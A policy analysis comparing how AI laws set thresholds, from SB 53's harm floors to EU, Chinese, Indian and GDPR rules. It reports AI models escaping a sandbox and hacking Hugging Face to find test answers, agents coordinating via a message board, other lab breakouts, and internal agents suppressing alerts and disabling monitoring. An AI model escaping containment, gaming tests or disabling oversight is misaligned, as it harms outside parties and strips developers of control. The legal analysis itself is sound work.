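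*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the gap is 0.74. With their average k, a developer who relied on compute alone would need about 80 times as much to close it. The reinforcement learning is unlikely to have used anything like that much compute, so counting its operations, as California does, would capture only a small part of the improvement.

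Progress in pretraining has also sped up. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on the same sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Under the scaling laws, each further reduction takes a larger multiple of compute, so bigger training runs alone probably can't explain the change. Ho and colleagues published their sixfold estimate in December 2025, before the acceleration began, so it may already be too low.

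## The minimum harm a law recognises, and the OpenAI incident it missed

California's SB 53 uses training compute to decide which models it covers, and defines the harm that their developers must plan for and report. An event normally counts only if it causes a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. OpenAI had no duty to tell the state, because nobody was hurt and the known damage was far below the minimum.

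### Catastrophic risk in SB 53

The California Legislature defined "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
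- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition leaves out risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. It also leaves out harm that a model causes in combination with other software, unless the model contributed materially. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count. If an AI-run cyberattack cost a company $300 million in repairs and reduced its market value by $5 billion, only the $300 million would count towards the minimum.

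Several of the law's duties depend on this definition. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of such risk from their internal use of frontier models. A company can leave lesser risks out of both. But it can't ignore its framework or mislead the public about complying with it, even if no harm results. In February, Fortune (2026) reported an early complaint of this kind from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

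### Critical safety incidents

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. An event qualifies if it fits any of these descriptions:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes a copy, and death or bodily injury results.
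- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't apply within an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

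The minimum harm that must be reported is lower for injuries than for property damage. If a loss of control breaks one person's wrist, the developer must report it, because a bodily injury doesn't have to be serious. If the model instead destroyed $900 million worth of data and hurt nobody, the developer would not have to report it unless the model had also deceived the developer.

It is also unclear when a catastrophic risk "materialises". One could argue that it materialises whenever a model does something that could have caused a catastrophe, even if the actual harm is small. The more natural reading is that it materialises only when the catastrophe happens. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a staff background paper for a hearing, takes the second view and summarises the reporting duty as covering death, bodily injury or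 more than $1 billion in damage.

SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers contains another, slightly wider definition of a critical safety incident. It covers any foundation model and includes property damage after a theft of weights. But this definition only helps decide which employees the chapter protects, namely those whose job is to manage the risk of such incidents, and doesn't widen what their employer has to report.

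### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had deliberately reduced the safeguards that normally stop them from attacking computers. It ran the test in a "sandbox", an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The models escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the public repository of AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

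The Assembly's paper quotes a Politico report that the models carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. They also reached accounts on several other online services. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI said the models were its own and called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

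Accounts differ on how many models took part. OpenAI mentioned GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a more capable model that it hadn't released. Politico counted two models and Bloomberg counted three. A company can run many copies of one model at once as separate agents. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack.

None of these accounts mentions an injury, or damage anywhere near $1 billion. In late July it was still unclear whether the models had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners.

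Other companies had similar incidents. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, because a misconfigured test environment had left the models connected to the internet. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta had also disclosed a breakout.

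### Why OpenAI had no duty to report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Mission Local, which reported the remark, didn't specify which part of the definition he meant, but the statute makes it fairly clear.

| Type of incident | What the break-in had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
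| Unauthorised access to weights | No clear match, since the models were after test answers | Access to a frontier model's weights; death or injury |
| Materialised catastrophic risk | A cyberattack without human oversight; evasion of the developer's control | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage |
| Loss of control | Loss of control | Death or injury |
| Deception of the developer | Subversion of OpenAI's controls | Clear deception of OpenAI |

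The models therefore did two of the three things listed in the definition of catastrophic risk. If the same intrusion had caused more than $1 billion of damage, OpenAI would have had to report it.

The deception provision comes closest to covering the incident because it sets no minimum of its own for casualties or damage. The models escaped by exploiting a flaw in OpenAI's software, which defeated the company's controls but didn't necessarily deceive anyone. They used stolen credentials against Hugging Face, not against OpenAI. To apply the provision, an official would need to show that the agents had hidden their activity from OpenAI and that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

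KQED's second reason why the law didn't apply was that it expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. This overstates the exclusion, which appears only in the deception provision and covers evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI's evaluation measured hacking skill. If someone had died after the models escaped from the same test, the exclusion would not have released OpenAI from its duty to report.

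It also did not matter that one of the models was unreleased, because SB 53 covers models that a developer uses internally as well as those it releases. The incident reporting form must include whether internal use was involved.

The reporting duty covers only frontier models, so if every model involved had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, OpenAI would have had no duty to report the incident, whatever the damage. But neither KQED nor the Assembly's staff gave this as a reason the incident fell outside the law, and analysts had already placed recent OpenAI models above the threshold in 2025. It is harder to tell whether the unreleased model was above it without knowing how far its training had gone. The injury and damage requirements were enough to exclude the incident anyway.

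The state's Government Operations Agency has since recommended wider incident reporting, a remedy that fits this explanation, among other changes in its report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The governor's office cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

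A report under SB 53 wouldn't have informed the public directly, because Cal OES keeps such reports confidential and will publish only anonymised totals each year from 2027. OpenAI voluntarily announced the intrusion eight days after it ended, so the public learned of it sooner than the state's 15-day deadline might have required OpenAI to tell officials. The reporting gap matters more when companies prefer to keep quiet. KQED noted in July that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often models had escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it.

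### How other laws define a reportable incident

The EU's AI Act sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage for a "systemic risk". The risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models and able to spread widely. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Large-scale discrimination can therefore qualify even if it injures nobody and destroys no property.

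Providers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines these as incidents that directly or indirectly lead to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

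EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right, so the theft of personal records could count as a harm even if no one could estimate the financial loss. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is more explicit. Its signatories, which include OpenAI, promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including cyberattacks, within five days.

Under these definitions, the Hugging Face break-in looks reportable. OpenAI could argue that the Act generally doesn't apply to testing before a model reaches the market, but GPT-5.6 Sol was already public. It could also reasonably question whether an intrusion that the victim stopped within days did "serious" harm. The EU's definition avoids the kind of numerical threshold that missed the incident, but the AI Office and the courts will have to settle what "serious" means.

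New York's legislature originally passed a wider reporting trigger than California's. Under the 2025 version of the RAISE Act, a developer had to report certain failures, such as a model acting autonomously when no user had asked it to, if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendments replaced this with definitions modelled on California's. New York will give developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days, but the shorter deadline won't help officials learn of an event that doesn't qualify. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three states, notes that Illinois also requires incident reports. Neither New York's law nor Illinois's was in force in July.

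### Senator Wiener and the vetoed bill

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. In July, Wiener told KQED that SB 53 was still a strong law. By September, he thought Newsom should have accepted the original bill, according to Pho's (2026) *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

According to the California Legislature's summary, SB 1047 would have required developers to report each "AI safety incident" to the state. The bill also had a severity floor, including $500 million of damage for some kinds of harm, but an incident qualified if it demonstrably increased the risk of harm on that scale, even if no one had been hurt. This could happen if, for example, a model acted autonomously without a user's request or a critical control failed. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the break-in increased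 the risk of a catastrophe, but the fact that its models escaped a sandbox and attacked a real company is fairly good evidence that it did.

Newsom objected to the bill for a different reason, arguing that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. That criticism also applies to SB 53, which he signed, because it still relies on a compute threshold. But OpenAI's incident fell outside the law because of the weaker reporting trigger, not the compute threshold.

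Negotiation helped shape that trigger. The California Assembly recorded in September 2025 that Wiener had amended SB 53 to address opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that industry lobbying had weakened the bill.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to face stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

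Under its proposal, a serious incident would be conduct that could get past an outside organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Because of the word "could", no minimum harm would have to occur, so the Hugging Face break-in would qualify. But the definition closely matches the July incident and may miss incidents that take a different form. It seems to leave out a model that escapes a sandbox but stays inside its developer's network, and one that shuts down a hospital's computers without exposing any data.

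In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one executive suggested that OpenAI could afford new safeguards more easily than its competitors could. OpenAI had described the engineering work as slow and expensive. An amendment can be sensible even if the company proposing it has a commercial motive, but lawmakers would do well to ask smaller developers what the monitoring would cost them.

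### The attorney general's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the break-in. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he sued the company on 16 November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". The complaint relies on older and more general law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and that its safety promises were deceptive.

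California sued OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack, asking a court to order the company to change its practices and give up the profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). By contrast, the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the incident.

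SB 53 leaves room for a public nuisance suit because its duties add to those under other laws. California's Civil Code treats a nuisance as public if it affects a whole community or "any considerable number of persons" at once, even if some of them suffer much more than others, so the attorney general wouldn't need to find 50 casualties. He would still have to persuade a court that nuisance law covers developing a risky AI model, and that the risk affected the public and not only Hugging Face. Both questions could take years to settle.

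The complaint also mentions a newer problem. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Those events may fit SB 53's deception provision better than the break-in does, because they seem to have happened during ordinary work and the agents acted against OpenAI's oversight. The state would still have to show that the agents used deceptive techniques and that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

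### Harms below the floor

The Hugging Face break-in was close to what safety researchers call a near miss, an event that could have ended in disaster but didn't. Other industries treat these events as warnings. American aircraft operators, for example, must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of a fire in flight, even if the crew puts it out and nobody is hurt. Investigators can then look for the fault before it causes a crash. But under SB 53, a developer whose model escapes generally has to report it only if someone is hurt or the model also deceived the developer.

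Small harms can add up to more than a law's threshold without any single incident reaching it. Suppose criminals use a frontier model to write scam messages, and 400,000 people lose $5,000 each. The losses total $2 billion, twice SB 53's $1 billion threshold, but they come from many separate frauds, not a single incident. The criminals are also directing the model, so it isn't acting without human oversight. The scheme therefore doesn't meet two parts of the definition, even though its total losses are larger than those of many events that do qualify.

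Privacy harms are hard to fit into a threshold based on bodily injury and property loss. If a model stole the medical records of a million people, none would have suffered bodily injury, and most would struggle to show a loss of property. A company might value the stolen database as its intangible property, but that value wouldn't measure the patients' loss.

Even deaths can fall outside an AI law's definitions. Boone reported that at least eight states have sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT encouraged paranoia in some users or coached people to kill themselves or others. Each death would count as a separate incident, far below the threshold of more than 50 people. A chatbot that gives a user terrible advice isn't obviously out of its developer's control, so the loss-of-control provision may not apply either. These cases are going through the courts under other laws.

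### The case for a high floor

Developers look for faults every day by trying to make their models misbehave. KQED reported that Anthropic's Mythos escaped from a sealed-off test system in April because a researcher had asked it to try. If the state required a report on every successful escape, Cal OES would receive many reports of tests that had worked as intended. Its staff might then miss serious incidents, and developers might test less to avoid the paperwork.

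A floor also makes the reporting duty easier to follow. A company usually knows whether an incident has injured someone, but whether it has caused "increased risk" is a judgement that regulators may later dispute. Reports can also be dangerous if they describe unfixed weaknesses, which is one reason SB 53 keeps them confidential.

Other laws cover lesser harms. California, for example, requires hacked companies to tell people when a breach exposes their personal information. If the models took such data, this duty would have fallen on Hugging Face, as the hacked company, and not on OpenAI, which knew far more about the cause.

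These arguments are stronger for planning duties than for reporting duties. Planning for every minor harm would be expensive, so it makes sense to reserve catastrophic-risk frameworks for catastrophes. A short confidential report costs much less, and the legislature wanted such reports to warn officials of emerging risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report that preceded SB 53, also supported systems for reporting adverse events.

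Ziosi and colleagues describe the whole law as a way to gather evidence while the technology is still uncertain, and want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. A casualty floor works against that aim because the state doesn't get the evidence until the harm has happened. Drafters could keep the $1 billion figure for the risks that companies must plan against and set a much lower threshold for reporting incidents to the state. They would still need to tell a dangerous escape apart from a routine test, perhaps by asking whether the model reached a system whose owner hadn't agreed to take part.

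## Release, company size and audience

Some threshold definitions depend on whether a company has released the product, how much the company earns or how many people use it, rather than on the model's abilities or the harm it does. A regulator can establish release, revenue and user numbers more easily than it can test a model for dangerous skills. But a company with no customers and hardly any revenue can have a dangerous model.

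### Release

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on providers that place a model on the EU market, which means making it commercially available there for the first time. The European Commission counts a model as placed on the market if it is offered through downloads, cloud services, apps with the model built in, or APIs (interfaces that let other companies' software use the model). The Act generally doesn't apply to research, testing and development before that point. Lawmakers explained in the recitals that they wanted to support innovation and respect scientific freedom.

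A company can't always avoid the duties by not releasing its model. In the Commission's view, a model also counts as being on the market if its developer uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. If a bank trained a general-purpose model and used it only to decide who gets a loan, the duties would apply even though no customer used the model. An AI company that uses an unreleased model to help design its next one has a better claim that the use is purely internal.

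A provider that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence needn't write technical documentation for authorities or for companies that build on the model, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Models with systemic risk don't qualify for this exemption.

China's main rules on chatbots and image generators, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023; English copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents), apply to services that generate content for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. The measures therefore don't cover a hospital whose chatbot answers only its own doctors, or a laboratory with an extremely capable model that it hasn't released.

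The measures don't define "the public". Open Legal Blog Archive's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (2023) warned that a broad reading of the term would make the exclusion for internal use unclear. A university that opens a chatbot to 40,000 students, for example, could hardly be sure whether the exclusion applied.

The Chinese government said it aimed to give equal weight to development and security, with "tolerant and cautious" supervision. The law firm Han Kun (2023) found the final text more forgiving of immature services than the April 2023 draft.

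Since March 2026, a separate set of Chinese rules has narrowed the research gap a little. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, an internal ethics committee must now review most AI activities. Outside experts may also have to review the riskiest ones, such as highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings. These reviews don't depend on a public launch, so they can cover work that the 2023 measures leave out.

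Only some duties under California's SB 53 depend on release. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Even before release, a large developer's safety framework must cover decisions to use a model extensively inside the company, and the developer must send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

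An earlier version of the bill would have made assessments of internal models public. Legislators replaced this with confidential summaries, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The committee still considered the summaries particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before a company releases a model.

Compliance Week points out that a provider can also launch a model while limiting access to approved organisations. In California, a release to one outside customer counts as deployment, and in the EU one business customer could be enough. In China, coverage depends on whether a short list of approved companies counts as the public.

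### When an unreleased model does damage

A developer with billions in revenue might be testing an unreleased model it trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The model could wipe the developer's own research servers. It could also escape from the test, as OpenAI's models did in July, and disable a hospital's computers, injuring a patient.

| Law | The developer's own servers | The hospital |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably no duty to report | Probably no duty to report |
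| China's 2023 measures | Don't apply | Don't apply |
| California's SB 53 | No report, unless the model deceived the developer or the damage exceeded $1 billion | Report within 15 days, and within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The EU result depends on how the Act defines testing "in real-world conditions", which its exclusion for pre-market testing doesn't cover. The Act defines this as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data. An escape doesn't fit that definition because it is an accident, and nobody intended the model to attack a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face was an easier case for the EU because one of the models was already public.

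As with other harms outside a definition, criminal and civil law could still apply to the attack, and the hospital might have to report the breach.

Whether the escape must be reported in California also depends on how far training has gone. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier-scale model, but the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 FLOP, and only incidents involving frontier models are reportable. If the model escaped at 8 × 10^25 FLOP, its developer could argue that it had nothing to report. The state could reply that the law defines a frontier developer as one that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which suggests that a model can be a frontier model from the start of training. The second reading fits the law's purpose better, but no court appears to have considered the point.

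### Revenue in California

SB 53 places heavier duties on developers with high revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, defines a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share its owner.

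| | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each model it deploys | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Not retaliate against safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | No | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
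| Publish summaries of its risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Risk a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The basic facts a smaller developer must disclose include the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. The developer doesn't have to test the model for dangerous abilities or say whether it has done so.

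The section of SB 53 that creates the $1 million penalty names only large developers (last row of the table), though summaries such as National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) mention the penalty without that limit. A smaller developer that concealed an incident would therefore break the law without risking this penalty. The attorney general could perhaps use California's general unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices of any kind, and employees can sue over retaliation whatever the company's size.

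The revenue threshold was $100 million earlier in 2025. The Assembly committee lists the increase to $500 million among the changes legislators made to address opposition. The September amendments also put developers below the threshold in a tier with lighter duties, and the bill's maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. A company with $300 million in revenue and a frontier model would have needed a full safety framework under the earlier threshold, but it doesn't under the final law.

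The revenue test measures a company's size but not whether it is behind the frontier, so it only partly serves the legislature's stated aim of sparing "smaller companies behind the frontier". A small company can be at the frontier, particularly if investors cover all its costs.

For example, a start-up might raise $2 billion and train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP before it sells anything. It would be in the lighter tier because investment isn't revenue, and a minority investor doesn't normally control the company, so the investor's own revenue doesn't count either. Even if the start-up then earned $2 billion in its first year of sales, it would stay in that tier until the following January, because the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue.

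The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have covered this company. It applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on compute, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A chip that performs 3.5 × 10^14 operations a second needs about 79 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that costs about $159 million, so almost any company renting such chips to train a frontier model would have met the threshold, whatever its revenue. The 2026 amendments replaced this test with California's revenue test.

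Revenue has some advantages over spending. Companies already calculate it for their accounts, it is the same whether they rent chips or own them, and it is a fair proxy for whether they can afford a compliance department. But it doesn't indicate how dangerous their models are. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly over the same worry, that smaller, specialised models might be at least as dangerous as the ones the bill targeted.

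### What a small developer must still do

In California, a small developer has duties only if its model is above the 10^26 threshold, however capable the model is. If the model is above the threshold and the company earns less than $500 million, only the lighter duties in the table apply.

The EU has no revenue threshold for general-purpose models. A start-up whose model carries systemic risk has the same duties as Google, including protecting the model against theft. But these duties depend on a release, so the start-up could have fewer duties in the EU than in California while it is still developing the model.

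In China, a small developer's duties depend on whom it serves. The 2023 measures cover a company as soon as it opens a chatbot to the public, whatever its revenue or the compute it used. The company must use lawfully sourced training data, handle complaints and act on illegal content.

### Public opinion in China

Article 17 of the 2023 measures also requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) describes the first group as technologies that can influence public opinion, such as forums or blogs, and the second as services that could encourage or organise collective action.

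China's April 2023 draft rules would have required a security assessment for every generative AI service offered to the public. The final version limited the requirement to services that can influence public opinion or mobilize the public (Library of Congress, 2023). Under that wording, a chatbot that only suggests recipes might not need an assessment.

In practice, the narrower wording seems to have made little difference to filing. The regulations don't explicitly define the criteria, and *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) found that filing applies to all public-facing AI services, including chatbots, image generators and APIs, even if a foreign company developed them. By 2025, generative AI made up nearly 88% of all registrations. A provider can't safely rely on arguing that its service doesn't influence public opinion, because officials decide which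 services do.

Enforcement has also become stricter. Legal 500 reports that the Cyberspace Administration launched a national campaign in April 2026 against failures such as missing filings, and opened a website for public complaints in June. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the authorities may take down unfiled services, especially those that have many users or generate illegal content.

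China uses the number of users as a threshold for AI companions, which simulate a personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Rules in force since July 2026 require providers to disclose that the companion is an AI and to guard against emotional dependency. Chambers reports that these services must also undergo a security assessment when they reach certain thresholds, such as one million registered users. Someone who becomes dependent on a companion with 50,000 users is no better off than someone on a larger service, but regulators can assess only a limited number of services, and the larger one can harm more people.

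The public-opinion test reflects what the government is most worried about. Article 4 prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, along with terrorism, discrimination and false information. The test is poorly suited to harms that need no audience. For example, a model that helps its developer's own staff design a toxin doesn't influence public opinion and isn't offered to the public.

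### Intermediaries in India

India's rules on synthetically generated information apply to intermediaries, the companies that host or pass on other people's content. Social media companies with more than 5 million registered users in India are "significant social media intermediaries".

These larger companies must check users' declarations about synthetic uploads. Under the wider 2021 rules, they must also appoint a chief compliance officer in India and publish regular compliance reports. A social network with 4 million users has none of these extra duties, but it must still act on unlawful material, like any other intermediary. Narula and Bajaj (2026), in *Regulating synthetically generated information*, note that the 2026 amendment also cut the time for resolving users' complaints from 15 days to seven.

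The number of users is a reasonable proxy for how far a fake can spread. Narula and Bajaj link the rules to the growth of India's online population from 250 million to over a billion in less than a decade, which outpaced digital literacy and encouraged scams. Their examples include the "digital arrest", in which criminals pose as police officers on a video call and frighten the victim into paying.

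A scam run through a deepfake video call, like one that uses a cloned voice on the phone, needs an audience of only one. A live call isn't an upload, so no platform asks the caller to declare that his face is synthetic. The call may pass through a very large messaging service, which can close the account after a complaint, but by then the victim has often paid. Platform duties also do little when someone plays a forged recording to an employer or hands it over on a memory stick, because they apply to the companies that carry content.

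It is also uncertain whether a chatbot's developer is an intermediary, since the chatbot composes its own answers and doesn't just pass on other people's. India's IT ministry has sometimes treated AI companies as intermediaries. In March 2024 it issued an advisory telling platforms to get its permission before offering under-tested AI models to Indian users, which was in effect a release test. It dropped the permission requirement two weeks later after start-ups protested.

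### Models in Indian and Chinese law

As of December 2026, India's legislation appears not to define general-purpose or frontier models. Government guidelines published in November 2025 concluded that India didn't yet need a separate AI law because existing laws could deal with many of the risks, but that the definition of an intermediary might need clarifying for AI systems that generate content themselves. A company could therefore train a model with 10^27 FLOP in Bengaluru, and the model's size and abilities wouldn't require it to notify anyone. If it offered the model to the public, the rules on content, consumer protection and personal data could apply, but it wouldn't have to assess whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

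China regulates generative AI much more heavily, but none of its binding rules sets a compute threshold. The result is nearly the reverse of California's. A public chatbot trained with 10^22 FLOP has to comply with the 2023 measures, while a 10^27 FLOP model that a company uses only for research does not.

Chinese authorities have considered the dangers of advanced models in other documents. The country's cybersecurity standards committee issued a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The framework isn't binding, but the Carnegie Endowment thought the new version discussed risks and remedies in more detail. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposed that China prepare for emergencies by testing models for dangerous capabilities and planning safety measures in advance for any model that crosses a set threshold. These tests would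 measure capabilities directly and wouldn't need a compute threshold.

A general AI law could introduce either kind of threshold. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the State Council, China's central government, has had such a law in its legislative plan since 2023. The national legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026. Scholars have published drafts, one of which would create separate duties for foundation models, but Legal 500 found no official draft. Caixin reported that Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, promised faster work on a comprehensive law on 3 November 2026. It also confirmed that China still had no national AI statute. Wang also promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI. If those standards become binding, they could cover training and internal use, which the 2023 measures exclude.

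## Automated decisions in European, Chinese and Indian law

The European Union, China and India all use their data protection statutes to regulate decisions that software helps to make, such as who gets a job, a loan or a welfare payment. The EU adds rules in the AI Act. The threshold in the EU's data protection rule depends mostly on how much a human took part in the decision. A decision can fall outside that rule because someone reviewed the software's recommendation, even if the reviewer agreed with it every time.

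### The two tests in Article 22

A French law of 1978 barred courts from judging a person's behaviour solely by automated processing (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). An EU directive extended the principle to other decisions in 1995, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, retains it in Article 22.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions about a person that are "based solely on automated processing" and that have legal effects on them or "similarly significantly" affect them. A company or public body may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on contract or consent, the person can still contest it, give their own view and demand that a human step in.

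A legal effect changes someone's rights, for example by cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit. The term "similarly significant" is vaguer. The GDPR's recitals give two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. In 2017 the Working Party, a group of national data protection authorities since replaced by the European Data Protection Board, advised that typical targeted advertising would not qualify. If an advertising system shows well-paid jobs mostly to men, a woman who never sees the adverts is worse off, but she would struggle to prove a significant effect and will probably never find out.

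### The reviewer who approves everything

The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR excludes many decisions. If an employee considers each automated recommendation before it takes effect, the decision is no longer solely automated and Article 22 doesn't apply. The person affected then has no right under it to human intervention or to contest the result. The GDPR's guarantee of "meaningful information about the logic involved" is also tied to decisions that Article 22 covers.

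To stop organisations from avoiding the rule on automated decisions by adding a nominal human reviewer, the Working Party said that human involvement must be meaningful. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome and should look at all the relevant information. These conditions are sensible, but outsiders can rarely check whether they are met. An employee who handles 400 files in an eight-hour day has an average of 72 seconds for each, but the person affected sees only a signed letter.

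Courts and regulators have applied these conditions to Uber. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found no evidence that their role was more than symbolic. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over software that had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reported that the investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. No human had reviewed the deactivations, according to Rijo's (2026) *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, so the authority didn't have to decide how good a review must be. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over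 drivers’ rights*, called the fine the second-largest in the history of European privacy law, and Uber has appealed it.

### Do reviewers correct the software?

Article 22 uses human involvement as a proxy for catching unfair results. Lawmakers assumed that a person in the process would notice and correct them, but the evidence for this assumption is mixed.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to screen CVs with a simulated AI system. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they worked alone or with an unbiased system. When the system favoured one race, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Professional recruiters might do better because they would have to work with whoever they picked, but they also have more files to review and less patience.

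Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found more encouraging results in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Software gave each call a risk score, and a technical fault made some scores wrong. The call workers didn't know about the fault, but they followed the software's recommendation less often when the score was wrong. They could read other records about the family, so they had grounds to disagree with the software.

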